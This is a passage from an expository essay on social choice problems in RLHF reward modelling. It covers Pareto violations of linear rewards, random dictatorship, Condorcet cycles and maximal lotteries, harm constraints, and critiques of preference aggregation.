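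This happens because the voters split two to one on every other pair. The rewards that best fit those votes are about 0.52 for Y, about 0.88 for Z, and near zero for W and X. A linear function can produce these values only by giving both features negative weights. X and W have nearly identical features, so any moderate θ gives them nearly the same reward, and ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

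Adding the three voters' arrows instead gives a direction of about 27 degrees, which ranks X above W. So the violation comes from how the fitting procedure weighs its data, and the preference space has no hole that could explain it.

More flexible reward functions don't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. These examples depend on very carefully placed responses, so they show that the Pareto condition can fail, but not how often it does in practice.

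The best linear reward satisfies the Pareto condition when the data are ideal, meaning that the differences between the compared responses are spread evenly over all directions and have equal length, provided that at least two voters have different directions. If the lengths vary, the reward can violate the condition. Even with ideal data, it doesn't always follow the majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. When each voter has one of two directions, following the majority means jumping from one to the other as support passes 50 per cent, and a compromise may be better.

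In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) leave the data unchanged and relax the linear reward. Suppose three responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only the rankings abc and cba, or total indifference. To get bca, they add a correction of 1.001 to b's reward. With a feature weight of θ = 1, the rewards of a, b and c are 0, 2.001 and 2.

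The method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the Pareto condition and follows the majority wherever cycles allow. This works for any votes and features, but each correction applies only to a particular response, so the system must score new responses with the linear part alone, which can still violate the axioms. A second version accounts for this. On one set of real annotations, its linear reward had 16 per cent fewer violations than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

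### Following a randomly chosen person

Random dictatorship avoids Chichilnisky's theorem by returning a lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI model with a single vector θ can give each person the same expected benefit without drawing a dictator, either exactly or as closely as we like. The result assumes that everyone's utility is linear in the features and that the model samples its answers. If two people have equal chances of being dictator and opposite preference directions, the vector is zero and the model chooses between two answers with equal probability.

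Ordinary RLHF already comes close to this. If the model samples its answers, utilities are linear, and the questions in training match those it gets in use, each person benefits exactly as much, on average, as they would from picking a random annotator for each question and following that annotator's choice. The equivalence disappears if further optimisation makes the model always choose the top answer.

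Random dictatorship may produce a total benefit far below the best possible. Suppose 99 people would each gain 1 unit of utility from answer A and one person would gain 1,000 from answer B. Random dictatorship chooses A 99 per cent of the time, for an expected total of about 108 units, while always choosing B would give 1,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit, though it was moderate in the four data sets they examined. This comparison again assumes that different people's gains can be measured on a common scale.

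### Cycles and Nash learning

A single reward function ranks all responses, so it can't represent a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward function matches all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also show that with three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows.

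The second result assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random from a distribution in which every ranking is possible. Linear preferences allow far fewer rankings. With ten responses and two features, the directions on the circle produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 strict rankings, because each of the 45 pairs changes order at only two points. Cycles can still occur, as they did for the agents at 0, 100 and 200 degrees, but we can't infer from the theorem how common they are in this case.

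Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward function with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses such that a response drawn from it has, on average, at least as many supporters as opponents against a response drawn from any other distribution. In a cycle of three colours with equal majorities, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. RLHF in principle gives the three colours equal rewards, so which one the model favours depends on small accidents of training. In the example with five people, the maximal lottery always selects blue, because blue beats both other colours.

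Developers can approximate a maximal lottery by Nash learning from human feedback, in which two copies of a model compete to produce the response people prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each annotator makes one comparison, this method's worst-case welfare loss is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee as annotators' choices become more reliable.

Allowing lotteries makes continuity possible but doesn't guarantee it. A maximal lottery, for example, does not vary continuously with preferences. With two answers, it gives A with certainty if 50.1 per cent prefer A, and B with certainty if 49.9 per cent do. If a model instead samples according to the Bradley–Terry reward with β = 1, its probabilities barely change between these two cases. In practice, Nash learning penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, which smooths the jump.

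### Where the model fits badly

The linear model leaves out several things that matter in real training.

Annotators may not be interchangeable. When a doctor and a patient compare two medical answers, a developer might reasonably give the doctor more weight on accuracy and the patient more weight on clarity. Anonymity rules this out if we apply it to everyone's overall preferences. Some developers fit a separate reward function for each group, which avoids averaging the preferences of very different people. They must then decide which function to use or how to combine them, so part of the aggregation problem remains. A system that follows each user's own preferences avoids the problem where answers affect only that user, though Halpern and colleagues note that this can narrow the information people see.

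Some objectives are hard constraints, which no point on the circle can represent. An example is the instruction to avoid harm first and be as helpful as possible otherwise. If the reward is helpfulness minus ten times harm, an answer that adds one unit of harm still gets a higher reward when it also adds eleven units of helpfulness. Increasing the weight on harm only raises this threshold, and in the limit the direction ignores helpfulness.

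Requiring every admissible direction to count harm negatively removes the hole. The directions then lie in one open half of the circle, where the arrows never cancel, so their sum gives a Chichilnisky rule that meets the Pareto condition. But the system can still accept more harm in exchange for more helpfulness. To prevent this, a developer has to exclude the harmful answers before ranking the rest. If people's directions for ranking the remaining answers are still unrestricted, the theorem applies to them as before.

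Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly limit harm to people by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person. The outcomes that satisfy all these limits, if any exist, form a convex set. Choosing the outcome with the highest total welfare in this set amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In data from 2,387 annotators, some people were worse off under ordinary RLHF than under a model that chose at random. The limits prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's limits were hard to meet.

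Finally, the result depends on which responses the developer compares. In the example with five people, everyone ranks green directly below red, as they might if green were a slightly worse paraphrase of red. Adding green made red overtake blue. Halpern and colleagues describe a condition that limits such effects. Under this condition, adding a response very close to an existing one should barely change the other rewards, and the two close responses should get nearly the same reward.

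This is a continuity condition on responses instead of preferences. The Bradley–Terry fit violates it, but a version that gives less weight to crowded groups of similar responses satisfies it if annotators' choices also change gradually from one response to a similar one. As in the dispute over Chichilnisky's topology, someone has to decide what counts as close, here by choosing features and a distance between them. A poor choice could make a correct answer and a subtly wrong one count as near-duplicates.

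### Whether to combine preferences at all

All of these methods assume that preferences are the right thing for an AI system to learn. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal those reasons. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that a person has no fixed rate at which to trade one for another. Such a person has no single direction θ, so the linear model can't represent them correctly, and there is no θ to average with other people's.

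They also point out that preferences can be malicious or ill-informed, and that pooling them doesn't make them acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. Different systems could follow different standards, so no single ranking would have to represent all of humanity.

This would make the mathematical problem less central, but people also disagree about standards. Halpern and colleagues observe that written principles for AI systems come from aggregation too, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, which leads back to the linear model.

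Negotiators can exchange reasons, change their minds, or fail to agree, whereas an aggregation rule must return an answer for every profile. Chichilnisky's theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that can end without a result. But a developer who has to release a system anyway needs a default for when negotiation fails. If that default combines the parties' positions by a fixed formula, the developer must again choose which of continuity, anonymity and unanimity to give up.
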